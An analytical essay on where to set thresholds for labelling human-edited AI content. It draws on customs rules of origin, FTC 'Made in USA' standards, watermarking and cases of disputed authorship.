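# Where to draw the line for labelling content as AI-made when humans edit it

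## Why edited works are hard to label

Laws, online shops and social platforms increasingly require or invite a notice on content made with artificial intelligence. These rules are easy to apply to an unedited picture from an image generator, but difficult to apply to a mixed work. A mixed work is a text, image, recording, video or game that contains both human-made and AI-generated material, or that a person made and AI edited, or the reverse.

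Suppose an editor asks a chatbot for a two-thousand-word magazine article about a town's flood defences, then rewrites about half of the sentences. For another article on the same subject, a reporter walks the embankment, interviews the engineers and writes the piece, then has a chatbot restyle every sentence to suit the magazine. The rewritten draft and the restyled article could look much the same in print, and could in principle contain an identical paragraph. But the person and the chatbot swapped roles between the two, and most people would probably want a rule to treat them differently.

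In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the creator of a text, who sets its elements and logical order, from its editor, who controls the wording. They point out that academic policies often let people use a machine to polish their own text without disclosing it, but often forbid "humanising" a machine's text to get it past a detector.

The first writer leaves traces in a text's structure, which tends to survive editing. Li and colleagues counted how the clauses in each text relate to one another (one elaborates on another, gives its cause, or attributes it to a source) and compared the counts, with 1 meaning an identical mix. Machine texts averaged 0.95 against their human-edited versions and human texts averaged 0.92 against their machine-polished versions, compared with 0.84 for human texts against fully machine-generated ones. But the scores had standard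 deviations of 0.07 to 0.12, as large as the gaps between the averages, so this measure alone would be weak evidence of who first wrote a single article.

Sometimes the whole dispute is whether AI wrote the first draft or edited a human's. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after the detection company Pangram attributed about 78% of its text to AI. *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a WIRED magazine report, adds that the author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI and says an editor made AI-assisted changes to the self-published version. The 78% figure fits either account, because it describes the wording of the finished book and doesn't show who wrote the first draft.

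*D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the problem with a grid that separates the origin of a text's content from the origin of its wording. This gives four types of text, and the paper applies three yes-or-no questions to each.

| Content | Wording | Any AI? | AI content? | Entirely AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | No | No | No |
| Human | AI (the restyled article) | Yes | No | No |
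| AI | Human (roughly, the rewritten draft) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI | AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each question could serve as a threshold test, a rule that decides whether a mixed work must, may or must not carry a given label. Only the middle question gives different answers for the two flood articles. It is also the hardest to answer from the finished text. Chen and colleagues' detector had the most trouble distinguishing fully machine-made text from machine content in human wording.

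### Marking, labels and who owes them

A label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. Marking is a sign of AI origin that people need software to read, such as a watermark embedded in the content or signed metadata attached to the file. A work can have one without the other.

Different parties may be responsible for marking and labelling. The EU's AI Act divides these duties most clearly (its exceptions are covered in "The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility"). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the toolmaker must ensure that content is marked, and anyone who uses the tool professionally, such as a publisher, must add a label where one is due. A platform that only hosts other people's content has neither duty, though the Commission strongly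 encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. In one of the Commission's examples, a deepfake on a personal Christmas card, the company behind the tool must mark the image, but the private person who sends the card doesn't have to label it under the Act.

Platforms also label content under their own policies. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* distinguishes labels based on the uploader's declaration, as on TikTok and YouTube, from labels a platform applies itself after finding metadata or other technical signs.

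Even good marking can be a misleading guide to labelling edited works, as the text watermark in Anthropic's Claude models shows. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, and ordinarily a random number decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces that random number with one derived from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit the pattern. Only words that Claude chose carry the pattern, so a light proofread by Claude may add too few of them for the watermark to register, while a translation by Claude carries it throughout, whoever wrote the original.

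If Claude was the chatbot used for both flood articles, the watermark should be strong in the restyled article, where the model chose nearly every word, and weaker in the rewritten draft, where half the sentences are the editor's. The article that a person researched and wrote would then have the stronger watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." A missing mark does not prove a human origin either, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, since the text may be too short or too heavily edited, or may come from a model or setting without reliable marking.

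### Provenance, authorship and truth

Marking is evidence of a file's provenance, the history of which tools and people handled it and what they changed. A provenance record stores that history. Provenance is separate from authorship, which concerns whose choices determined the work and who is responsible for it. Both are separate from whether the work is true.

In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Kerstin Cable of the University of Kent describes drafting an article by hand in a notebook, photographing the notes and having ChatGPT transcribe them. Cable then corrected the transcript, approved copy-edits one at a time, asked for two checks of the argument, and occasionally pasted in a sentence that the tool had worded better. A human colleague read the result. A full provenance record would list many passes through an AI system, yet Cable reasonably claims authorship. The record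 also would not show whether the article's claims are correct.

The same goes for the flood articles, where the reporter may have written down the wrong height for the embankment and the chatbot may have produced the right one. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation rules, notes that provenance tools verify which device or program produced a file and whether anyone has modified it since. They cannot verify that a human made it without AI help, or that it is true. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns against assuming that synthetic content is false. Readers seem prone to this mistake. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe people discounting accurate text once they learn that AI produced it (see "What people take an AI label to mean").

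### What a label is for

Rule-makers have at least four purposes in mind for labels besides certifying truth. The first is preventing deception, which the Commission's guidelines put first, along with impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale. The guidelines also mention the second, informed decisions and consumer protection, which means telling buyers what they are paying for. The third is protecting human trades. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026), a report on a research workshop, lists the long-term consequences for creative professions among the serious issues that generative AI has raised, alongside copyright and authorship. The fourth is allocating rights, because copyright requires someone to decide which parts of a mixed work a person can own.

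These jobs put the line in different places, as the restyled article shows.

If the aim of a label is to prevent deception, an article that a reporter wrote and a chatbot restyled probably doesn't need one. Readers will assume that someone went to the embankment and spoke to the engineers, and someone did. A chatbot's draft that an editor rewrote is more worrying, because nobody did that reporting. But a subscriber who pays for the reporter's prose would want to know that a chatbot had restyled it. If the aim is to protect jobs, reporters and copy-editors could want opposite answers, because the restyled article kept a reporter employed but may have put a copy-editor out of work. For rights, a yes or no for the whole work doesn't fit. The photography and visual-technology site Kaptur summarises the US position as protection only for the portions that a human authored. The editor who rewrote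 half of the chatbot's draft has a fairly clear claim to those sentences. The reporter's claim to the restyled article depends on how much of the original expression remains, and it might be weaker.

So the article with more human work could go unlabelled if the label serves one purpose, but need a label more than the other article if it serves another. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, argue that different objectives call for different label designs. They seem to call for different thresholds too. Judging whether a threshold is in the right place requires knowing what the label is for, and many rules serve several purposes at once.

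### Two errors and who pays for them

A threshold test can err by labelling work that is mostly human-made or by failing to label work that is mostly AI-made, and the two errors harm different people.

Wrong labels hurt creators. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, once put "Made with AI" on photographs whenever the metadata showed an AI tool. Photographers who had only retouched or colour-corrected a picture objected. As Kaptur recounts, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and, for lightly edited images, moved the notice into a menu. Whether the original label was an error depends on its purpose, since it was accurate as a statement of provenance but badly wrong as a warning against deception. Meta's own research found that users cared mostly about whether a picture was "real".

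Writers can lose a publisher or an agent before anyone has established whether or how they used AI. In September, Stargardter and Cheng's *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI* (2026) reported that the publishers of the prize-winning novelist Thelyson Orelien were defending him against the accusation, which he denied. A month later one of them, Boréal, dropped him. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026), on the news page of the writing-software company Entangled Text, reported that an outside analysis had found AI-related traces in the metadata of some files, but that Boréal said it could not establish exactly what part AI had played. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's British agent dropped her amid similar uncertainty, and The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports her denial. Nobody has shown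 publicly whether either decision was right.

Even a careful test produces many false positives. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts will flag ten of every thousand manuscripts that people wrote without AI.

Missing labels hurt readers and buyers, who get something other than what they thought, and human competitors, who lose sales to cheaper work. Each loses a little and mostly never finds out, so missing labels probably draw fewer complaints than the total harm warrants. Labelling some AI works may also make the missed ones more credible. In an early essay, *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz feared that labelling some AI media would suggest that everything unlabelled was free of manipulation.

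Older warning labels give some idea of how often platforms label content unnecessarily or fail to label it when they should. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning although their information was benign, and 7.7% carried none although their information was harmful or misleading. The percentages do not transfer to AI labels because the COVID-19 labels were based on a video's topic. However, unnecessary labels might also outnumber missing ones when a platform uses a crude automatic signal to label AI content.

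Sekwenz also writes that a false label can lead to demotion, removal and damage to reputation. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million statements in the EU's database of moderation decisions on content categorised as "synthetic media". Roughly 130 million reported a removal and 1.4 million a label. These figures suggest that content in this category often faces something harsher than a label, although the database does not establish that synthetic origin was the reason for any of these decisions.

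Moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. A label for any AI use would miss little if everyone complied, but it would cover a large share of content. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) cites industry estimates that up to 74% of newly published web pages contain some AI-generated content. A label on three out of four pages would not help readers choose between them. The paper also warns that people may dismiss any product made using AI, even when the human authorship is intact.

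### Four questions for every test

Customs officers, copyright examiners, shops and standards bodies have come up with tests that could be used to decide when a mixed work counts as AI-made. We can compare these tests by asking what each one counts, what evidence it needs, who declares the result, and what the easiest way to change that result would be.

What a test counts is less obvious than it sounds, even for something as plain as "the amount of AI editing". Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split that amount into scope, the share of words that the AI affected, and intensity, the average size of the change to those words on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is the product of the two:

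total editing = scope × intensity

Multiplying the share of words a chatbot changes by the intensity of the changes can give very different articles the same score. If it changes 80% of the words at an intensity of 0.25, the score is 0.2. If it completely replaces one fifth of the article, at an intensity of 1, the score is also 0.2. The first article has had a light polish throughout, while the second may have a new, machine-made conclusion. Other tests are based on money, processing steps, creative choices or changes of meaning. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) similarly concludes from research on style that editing can bring a text closer to its author's style and still leave it measurably machine-like, so the verdict depends on which of the two one measures.

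Evidence of how a work was made may lie in the finished work, in the file's metadata or in the history of its making. The history is hard to prove, though it sounds like the best evidence of the three. O'Connor Mertens gave her agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, but the agent wrote that a "significant question-mark" remained over the novel, according to a letter reposted by the Substack writer Schmidt. Several companies now sell software that logs a writer's keystrokes and revisions. According to 凤凰网, Max Spero, the head of Pangram, objects that such a log can record the typing without showing where the words came from. The objection looks sound, though Spero sells a rival kind of evidence.

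The declaration of whether a work is AI-made may come from its maker, the toolmaker, the publisher, the platform or a public office. Makers know best how the work was made, but they also have the most to gain by distorting that account. Platforms have less of a stake in any one work, but they usually see only the file.

The less effort it takes to change a test's result, the more the test relies on honesty. A token edit is a small change made mainly to alter how a work is classified. Adding one human sentence is enough to change the answer to "Entirely AI?" from yes to no. Under "Any AI?", a single machine-corrected comma puts the label on an otherwise human article, and no amount of later human rewriting removes it. Claude's watermark handles token edits rather better. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, after which, the company says, it is arguable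 whether the text is still AI-generated. "AI content?" suits the flood articles best, and changes of wording should not affect its answer. However, that answer usually depends on what the maker discloses, so the maker can change it most easily by leaving a box unticked.

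## Customs rules on when processing changes a product's origin

Customs officers were classifying mixed goods long before the question of labelling mixed works arose. If a flashlight has a Chinese casing and a light source from North Carolina, and workers in Vermont screw the two together, its importer still has to declare one country of origin.

EU law gives every product exactly one origin under its ordinary rules, mostly for practical reasons. (Trade agreements have separate origin rules, which a product may fail to meet altogether.) The duty on an imported product depends on what it is, what it is worth and where it comes from, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on Non-Preferential Rules of Origin* (2022). Anti-dumping duties, quotas, embargoes and government purchasing rules also apply to named countries. A legislature could in principle charge each part of a flashlight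 at its own country's rate, but then someone would have to trace the origin of every part. Tomatoes grown and harvested only in Morocco are Moroccan, but when more than one country is involved in making a product, customs officials need a test to determine its origin.

An AI label could say "partly", which a customs declaration can't. But any rule that requires a yes or no for a mixed work must settle the same question as customs law, which is when later changes give something a new origin. Courts have been finding problems with the various answers for more than a century.

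### A new name, character or use

The main American test is substantial transformation, under which a product originates in the country where processing gave it a new name, character or use. This wording comes from a dispute about corks for beer bottles.

The brewer Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain and used them in bottles of beer that it exported. An 1890 law refunded 99% of the duty on imported materials if a company used them to manufacture goods in the United States and then exported the goods. The brewer claimed $27,000, arguing that its treatment had turned the Spanish corks into American manufactures. Workers sorted and branded the corks, blew out the dust, bugs and worms, washed and steamed them, sealed their pores in a secret bath of glycerin and alcohol, and dried them. The treatment took one to three days. Without it, the corks would have spoiled the beer.

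The Supreme Court refused the refund in *Anheuser-Busch v. United States* (1908), although the brewer's work on the corks was skilled and necessary. Justice McKenna wrote that "a new and different article must emerge", and that a cork put through the brewer's process "is still a cork." On this reasoning, an AI draft that an editor checks, trims and tidies would still be the chatbot's article, even if the editing made it publishable.

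A shoe case from 1982 is closer to AI labelling because it concerned what shoppers should know. Uniroyal made shoe uppers in Indonesia that were complete shoes except for the outsole. Stride-Rite bought them, attached soles in the United States and sold the shoes as Sperry Topsiders. US law requires a mark of origin on foreign goods so that the "ultimate purchaser" can decide whether to buy them. If Stride-Rite had substantially transformed the uppers, it counted as that purchaser, and nobody had to tell shoppers where the uppers were made. Customs decided that attaching the soles was not a substantial transformation and refused entry to 82 unmarked pairs.

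In *Uniroyal, Inc. v. United States* (1982), Judge Maletz sided with Customs. Making twelve pairs of uppers took about four hours and attaching the soles took half an hour. The uppers also cost about eight times as much in labour. Maletz called the upper "the very essence of the completed shoe" and compared adding the sole to sewing buttons on a dress shirt. He reasoned that the marking law would be easy to defeat if work like that removed the duty to mark.

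The leather in those uppers came from the United States, but this didn't make the shoes American, because the Indonesian workers had already turned it into something else. By the same reasoning, if a reporter gives a chatbot interview notes and the chatbot writes the article, the article counts as AI-made, because the chatbot turned the notes into something else. This result is awkward, because many reporters would object that getting the notes was the hard part.

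In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Barnett considered Energizer's claim that its military flashlight was of American origin under a government purchasing law that does not cover Chinese goods. About fifty parts, nearly all from China, arrived at a plant in Vermont, where workers assembled, tested and boxed each flashlight in about seven minutes.

Barnett found no substantial transformation. No part changed shape or material, and each kept its name. A lens ring, for example, was still called a lens ring once it was inside the flashlight. Each part's use was fixed before it arrived, and the Chinese supplier had cut the wires to length. Barnett watched a video of the assembly and judged it simple, noting that nineteen of the parts were screws, washers or nuts.

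Energizer replied, reasonably, that none of the parts could work as a flashlight until someone put them together. The law firm Barnes Richardson describes a debate over whether to look for a new name, character or use in each part, as Barnett did, or in the product as a whole. The choice can decide the case. In an earlier dispute that Barnett discusses, a court held that the 275 parts of a cordless telephone became something new when assembled. Barnett acknowledges that no fixed number of parts or minutes separates simple assembly from transformation.

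Energizer also pointed to the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose rules counted assembly as simple only if it involved five or fewer parts. Barnett answered that those rules might be deliberately lenient to help member countries trade with one another, while the purchasing law had a different aim. So the same seven minutes of work could change a product's origin under one law but not the other.

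Texts raise the part-or-whole problem too. If an editor takes unchanged sentences from several AI drafts and arranges them into an argument that no draft contained, the article as a whole is new.

The chatbot's draft about flood defences was a magazine article before an editor rewrote half its sentences, and it still is. Its name and use have therefore not changed, which leaves only its character to decide. In the older cases that Barnett surveys, cosmetic changes were not enough. One court held that galvanising was enough, because it turned strong, brittle steel into a softer sheet that manufacturers could shape. An editor who keeps the draft's facts, structure and conclusion has probably made only a cosmetic change, so the article stays AI-made. By the same reasoning, the reporter's article stays human-made after a chatbot restyles it. Asking "AI content?" led to the same answers for both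 articles.

### Change of tariff heading

The name, character and use test leaves so much to the judge that many origin rules rely on product codes instead. Customs authorities classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international code book divided into chapters, then headings, then subheadings. Under a tariff-shift rule, a product originates in the country where its foreign materials moved to a different chapter, heading or subheading, depending on the rule. Woven cotton cloth is in chapter 52 and pillowcases are in chapter 63. If the rule requires a change of chapter, sewing the cloth into pillowcases would be enough, but bleaching it would not, because bleached cloth is still in chapter 52.

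Two people using the same tariff code book should usually reach the same answer, which is much better than arguing about whether a product's essence has changed. But a product's code can change after very little work, so the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists changes that don't qualify on their own. They include a new end use, taking a product apart, simple repacking, and diluting a material with water without materially altering it.

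A tariff-shift rule for text would need its own set of headings, such as news article, short story, play and contract. Editing rarely moves a work from one heading to another. If a person replaced every word of an AI-written article, the rule would still count it as AI-made because it would still be an article, which is too strict. The rule would also be too lenient, since setting out an AI short story as a play would make it a human work even if most of the dialogue stayed the same. Finer headings might help a little, but they would also make it easier to change a work's origin by calling it something else.

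The exclusion for dilution applies better to AI labelling. Adding human-written filler to a machine-written article lowers the AI's share of the words without changing the article much.

### Value share

Other origin rules count money. A value share is the part of a product's value or cost that comes from one source. To find the local share, one subtracts the materials that came from elsewhere:

value share = (value − non-originating materials) ÷ value

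Energizer's flashlight cost $23.55, of which $12.96 went on imported parts:

(23.55 − 12.96) ÷ 23.55 = 0.45

By cost, the flashlight was 45% American, enough to meet a 35% threshold but not a 50% one. Barnett gave the figure little weight because he considered cost a subsidiary factor at best and was unwilling to let seven minutes of labour count for so much.

He also cites an older ruling, *National Hand Tool*, that rejected value added as a factor. The court worried that importers who did identical work could face different marking requirements because they sold at different prices. The formula has this problem if "value" means the selling price. With the same parts and the same seven minutes of work, the flashlight is 45% American at $23.55 and 57% American at $30.

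Imported material can sometimes count as local content. A US scheme of duty-free treatment for developing countries required a local share of at least 35% of a product's value. In *Drexel Chemical Company v. The United States* (2003), the US Court of International Trade held a trial on whether chemicals imported into Malaysia to make herbicides had been substantially transformed twice there. If they had, their value could count towards Malaysia's share. Similarly, if a person turned an AI outline into detailed notes and then turned the notes into an article, the outline's value would count as human.

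These problems are manageable for flashlights, but the formula fails for edited text. Suppose a draft costs five cents to generate and an editor costs $40 an hour. If the draft counts as the foreign material, the human share is the editing cost divided by the total cost.

| Editing time | Cost of editing | Human share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | 0% |
| 4.5 seconds | $0.05 | 50% |
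| 1 minute | $0.67 | 93% |
| 1 hour | $40.00 | 99.9% |

An editor would pass a 50% threshold in about the time it takes to fix a comma, so a token edit would be enough. The exact prices hardly matter, since even if the draft cost a dollar, the editor would need only a minute and a half. If the reporter spent two days on the other flood article, its human share is also above 99.9% after the chatbot restyles it, so the formula doesn't distinguish the two articles.

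Using the selling price makes this worse. If a magazine pays $300 for a draft that a person submitted without editing, the human share is (300 − 0.05) ÷ 300, or 99.98%.

One could instead price the draft at what a human writer would have charged for it. If a person would have needed five hours at the same hourly rate, the draft is worth $200, and an hour of editing is a sixth of the total. If a person would have needed two hours, the same editing is a third. This method depends on a guess about how long a person would have taken, whereas customs values mostly start from what someone paid for the goods. Counting words or information avoids prices, but has its own difficulties (see "Whether the AI share of an edited work can be measured").

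### The EU's last substantial processing

Under EU law, a product made in more than one country originates in the country where it underwent its "last, substantial, economically justified processing or working". A business equipped for that work must have done it, and the work must result in a new product or represent "an important stage of manufacture".

For some goods, an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* (2015) sets out what processing is enough to change a product's origin, such as processing that changes its tariff heading or adds a certain percentage of value. For other goods, officials decide case by case. If the processing in the last country is not enough, the product takes the origin of the country that supplied the major portion of its materials, by value or by weight, according to the European Commission's *Non-Preferential Rules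 of Origin*.

The word "last" matters a lot for edited works. If both edits count as important stages of manufacture, the rewritten draft is human-made because a person worked on it last, and the restyled article is AI-made because a chatbot did. Maletz's reasoning about the essence of a shoe suggested the opposite labels. A rule based on "last" would also reward anyone who had a person make the final pass.

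That pass would have to be substantial, however. The EU lists minimal operations that never confer origin, and most have a rough counterpart in editing.

| Minimal operation on goods | Rough counterpart in a text |
|---|---|
| Washing, or removing damaged parts | Correcting spelling and punctuation |
| Sorting, or cutting up | Reordering or trimming paragraphs |
| Repacking | Changing the layout or the file format |
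| Attaching marks or labels | Adding a byline |
| Simple assembly of parts | Joining generated passages together |
| Change of use | Publishing a report as a blog post |

A combination of minimal operations doesn't change a product's origin either. This is probably the part of customs law most worth borrowing for AI labels. Under this rule, fifty tiny edits would never count as a large one, whereas they would under any test that adds edits together.

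Customs operations correspond only loosely to edits, though. Trimming a paragraph could remove the only evidence against an article's conclusion, which may matter more than rewording every sentence. The EU list covers only "simple" cutting and assembly, so someone still has to judge what is simple.

The European Commission adds that designing plans, inspection, testing and quality control never count as processing. Applied to text, this rule would exclude writing the prompt and checking the facts. Few people would mind excluding a one-line prompt, but readers care whether an editor has spent a day verifying a machine's claims about an embankment, even if not a word changes. The EU's AI Act gives much more weight to human review (see "The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility").

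### Processing done to avoid a duty

The EU rule also requires the processing to be "economically justified". Article 33 of the same regulation rules out any operation if the available facts show that its purpose was to avoid duties or other trade measures, and the leading case on this point concerns motorcycles.

In June 2018 the United States put extra duties on European steel and aluminium, and the EU answered with duties on American goods. The EU rate on Harley-Davidson's motorcycles rose from 6% to 31% on 22 June, and a further rise to 56% was due by June 2021. Three days after the first rise, the company told the US securities regulator that it would shift production for the EU out of the United States "to avoid the tariff burden", which it put at about $2,200 per motorcycle. It chose its factory in Thailand, and Belgian customs accepted the motorcycles as Thai. The Commission asked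 Belgium to revoke those decisions, and Belgium objected but complied.

The EU General Court upheld the Commission's decision in *Harley-Davidson Europe and Neovia Logistics Services International v Commission* (2023). The judges read "purpose" as the principal or dominant purpose, so a company can have other reasons for moving production and still lose. If a move coincides with a new duty, officials may presume that the aim was to avoid it, and the company must prove otherwise. Reasons it puts together afterwards don't help. Harley-Davidson produced no board decision or similar document showing that it had planned the move before the duties. Because the judges found that the move's main purpose was to avoid the duties, they did not need to consider how real or substantial the work in Thailand was.

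On appeal, Harley-Davidson argued that Article 33 should apply only to moves that would make no sense without the duty. The advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, also took a narrower view of the rule. According to VATupdate's *ECJ Customs C-297/23 P Harley-Davidson Europe AG Opinion* (2024), the advocate general distinguished avoiding a tariff from manipulating origin to circumvent one, and treated saving on tariffs as an economic reason like any other.

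The Court of Justice dismissed Harley-Davidson's appeal in November 2024 (case C-297/23 P), though the company's argument seems to make ordinary business sense. According to Mayer Brown's *Court of Justice Rules on Harley-Davidson Relocation Appeal* (2024), the Court confirmed that avoidance need only be the dominant purpose of a move, and that officials must establish this from objective facts. The relevant purpose is the one the company had when it decided to move, according to EY's *European Court of Justice holds relocating production won't enable company to escape* (2024). If that purpose was avoidance, the product's origin depends on where the major portion of its materials came from, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *EU Customs Origin Rules Tighten* (2024).

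Article 33 disregards work done mainly to change a classification, even when the work is substantial, as it was in Harley-Davidson's case. Similarly, a writer might rewrite a whole AI draft because their publisher refuses AI-labelled books. The writer's main purpose is to escape the label, so under the same rule the rewriting would not count and the book would be labelled AI-made, even if hardly any of the AI's wording survived. That might be correct if the label exists to tell readers where the ideas came from, but it is perverse if the label exists to protect human trades, because the threat of a label has caused a person to do a great deal of writing.

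A writer's purpose would also be hard to prove. Harley-Davidson told a regulator its motive, but writers seldom state theirs. Revising a draft just after a detector flagged it might be some evidence, but a writer whose own work had been wrongly flagged might do the same. The rule would probably catch people who were open about their reasons and miss most of the others.

### Light assembly and transshipment

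In the shoe and flashlight cases, a company did nearly all the work in one country and left a short final step for the country whose origin was more useful to it. Uniroyal and Energizer openly argued that this step was enough to change the product's origin. The incentive to change origin is the difference in how the two classifications are treated, which was access to government buyers for Energizer and 25 percentage points of duty for Harley-Davidson.

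Transshipment is a cruder practice in which goods pass through a third country, with little or no processing, and leave under that country's name. When the United States introduced country-by-country duties in 2025, President Trump set a 40% rate for goods that customs officers found had been transshipped to evade the tariffs. The equivalent for text is putting one's own name on an unedited AI draft. Such cases are hard to detect, but they don't require a subtler definition, since the EU's list of minimal operations already includes repacking and relabelling.

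Changing the origin of goods is slow and expensive. Harley-Davidson expected its move to require new investment and take at least 9 to 18 months. But an editor can make a token edit in seconds, and software can make thousands, so a threshold strict enough to discourage manufacturers might not discourage writers.

### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

Barnett had a parts list, cost sheets, assembly instructions and a video of the work, but the evidence was still inconsistent. One list of the flashlight's parts had 55 distinct components and another had 36, largely because the lens head arrived partly assembled. A court will have far more trouble with an article, which has no parts list. Barnett also remarked that someone could conceivably take the flashlight apart again, whereas nobody can turn a pillowcase back into a bolt of cloth. An edited text is like the pillowcase, because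 the printed version of a reworked paragraph doesn't show which phrases were there before.

Customs officers can also hold the importer responsible for declaring the origin correctly. The importer should know what processing took place in the last country of production, and officers can keep the goods in a warehouse until they are satisfied. A text posted online usually goes through no such check. Its author may have drafts and chat logs, but can choose which to show.

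The most serious difficulty is that customs law ignores machines when deciding origin. Under the EU rules, the origin of the plant, tools and energy used to make a product does not affect the product's own origin, so cloth woven in a Portuguese mill on German looms is Portuguese. If a chatbot is a machine in this sense, everything people make with one is human-made, including the unedited draft. Applying any of these tests to AI means treating the chatbot as a country where production takes place, and customs law gives no reason to do that. Someone who sees AI as just another tool could accept every ruling about corks, shoes and flashlights and still see no reason for a label.

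## "Made in" claims and how much must come from one place

Customs officers have to assign every import to a country, but "Made in USA" is a voluntary claim for most products. A few American laws require origin labels on things like cars and clothes. Where the claim is voluntary, a regulator can refuse it without deciding which country should be named instead. The seller can also qualify the claim by saying which part of the work happened where.

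The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, regulates these claims. FTC staff guidance gives the example of a treadmill assembled in the United States from an imported motor, frame and display. The assembly counts as a substantial transformation, so the treadmill is American under the customs test. But the seller can't call it "Made in USA", because all the major parts are foreign. The seller can call it "Assembled in U.S.A." instead.

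Regulators could treat a mixed work the same way, and refuse to let its publisher call it "human-made" without requiring an AI label.

### The "all or virtually all" standard

The FTC set out its standard for "Made in USA" claims in a 1997 policy statement, after consumer research, and turned it into a binding rule for labels in 2021. *Made in USA Labeling* (eCFR, 2021), codified at 16 CFR Part 323, allows an unqualified label only if final assembly or processing and all significant processing happen in the United States, and "all or virtually all" of the ingredients or components come from there. The rule also covers synonyms such as "built", "created" and "crafted".

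There is no fixed percentage. FTC staff look at how much of the manufacturing cost is American, how many steps separate the foreign content from the finished product, and how much that content matters to the product's form or function. Their worked examples show how these factors interact.

| Product | Foreign content | "Made in USA"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Inexpensive Swiss movement | No | The watch can't tell the time without it |
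| Table lamp | Base | No | Cheap, but a significant part of the finished lamp |
| Gold ring | Gold | No | Valuable, and only one step back from the ring |
| Clock radio | Petroleum used to make the plastic case | Probably | Many steps back, and insignificant |

The watch is the most useful of these examples for AI labelling. By cost it is nearly all American, so a test based on value share would allow a "Made in USA" label. Suppose a columnist writes 950 words of a thousand-word column and a chatbot writes the other 50, which contain the central argument. The AI wrote only 5% of the words, but the argument is as essential to the column as the movement is to the watch. If the chatbot had only suggested whom to interview, its contribution would be more like the petroleum.

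This standard is hard to evade with token edits. Adding American work to the watch doesn't help it qualify as American-made, because the Swiss movement is still inside. Similarly, a person could add any number of sentences to the column without making the argument theirs.

The standard is vague enough that two careful people could disagree about whether a foreign part is negligible. The staff guidance also doesn't bind the Commission.

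### Saying which part came from where

A seller who can't meet the standard can still make a qualified claim, such as "60% U.S. content" or "Couch assembled in USA from Italian Leather and Mexican Frame". The claim must be true, but even a true claim can mislead. For example, if a treadmill's few American parts, including the handlebar covers and the power key, account for about 3% of the cost of all its parts, FTC staff would consider "Made in USA of U.S. and Imported Parts" deceptive because it suggests a much bigger American contribution. By the same logic, a publisher shouldn't describe a novel as "written by a human author and AI" if the human wrote only the dedication and a few chapter titles.

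Vague verbs can also mislead. If a company invents a product in Seattle and makes it in Bangladesh, "Created in USA" is deceptive, since buyers will probably take "created" to mean "made". "Designed in USA — Made in Finland" is acceptable if it is accurate. Many people who use chatbots would say they "created" the result. Perhaps they did, in the sense that they came up with the idea, but a reader would probably assume they wrote it.

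The publisher could label the two articles about flood defences more specifically, describing one as "reported by a person, reworded by AI" and the other as "drafted by AI, rewritten by an editor". Readers who want original reporting or human prose could then tell which article to choose, which they couldn't do if both had the same label.

"Assembled in USA" has its own threshold. FTC staff allow it for a lawn mower with 15 to 20% foreign content, but not for a computer that workers screw together from imported components. An "Edited by a human" label would need a similar minimum, or anyone who skimmed a chatbot's draft could use it.

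Since adding a little local work doesn't help, the easiest way to get around the standard is to imply the claim without making it. The guidance describes an imaginary camera company that makes its lenses in America and imports most of its other parts. In its advertisement, the company warns against "Imported Imitations" and praises American workers, and everything it says about the lenses is true. FTC staff would judge the overall impression, which is that the camera is American. A publisher could do much the same by advertising its "human storytellers" while using chatbots to draft most of its books.

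### The Elk River harnesses

On 17 November 2026 the FTC announced a case against Elk River, an Alabama company that makes safety harnesses for people who work at heights. According to San Bernardino American News' *FTC Hits Elk River With $4.4M Over Made in USA Claims* (2026), the company used "Made in USA", "American-made" and "#madeinalabama" on its labels, website and social media. The FTC alleges that Elk River did the final assembly in Alabama but that most of the components and materials came from abroad, including some that the harnesses need to work safely.

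The proposed settlement includes a judgment of $4.4 million, but the company would pay only $72,527 because it can't afford the rest. It would owe the full amount if it turned out to have misrepresented its finances. The FTC still listed the case as pending ten days later (Nordqvist, 2026, *FTC harness case shows what companies need to substantiate*).

Companies that break an earlier FTC order can pay more. The home-goods retailer Williams-Sonoma agreed to a civil penalty of $3,175,387 after advertising imported products as American while under such an order, according to the Justice Department's *Williams-Sonoma Ordered to Pay Record Civil Penalty*.

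A case from April 2026 resembles the dispute over Stride-Rite's shoes. The FTC alleged that Oak Street Bootmakers sold footwear as "handcrafted 100%" in the United States although some uppers came from the Dominican Republic and some outsoles from Brazil. In the Stride-Rite case, a judge had to decide whether attaching a sole gave the shoe a new origin. The FTC only has to show that Oak Street's boots are not "all or virtually all" American, without deciding where they come from.

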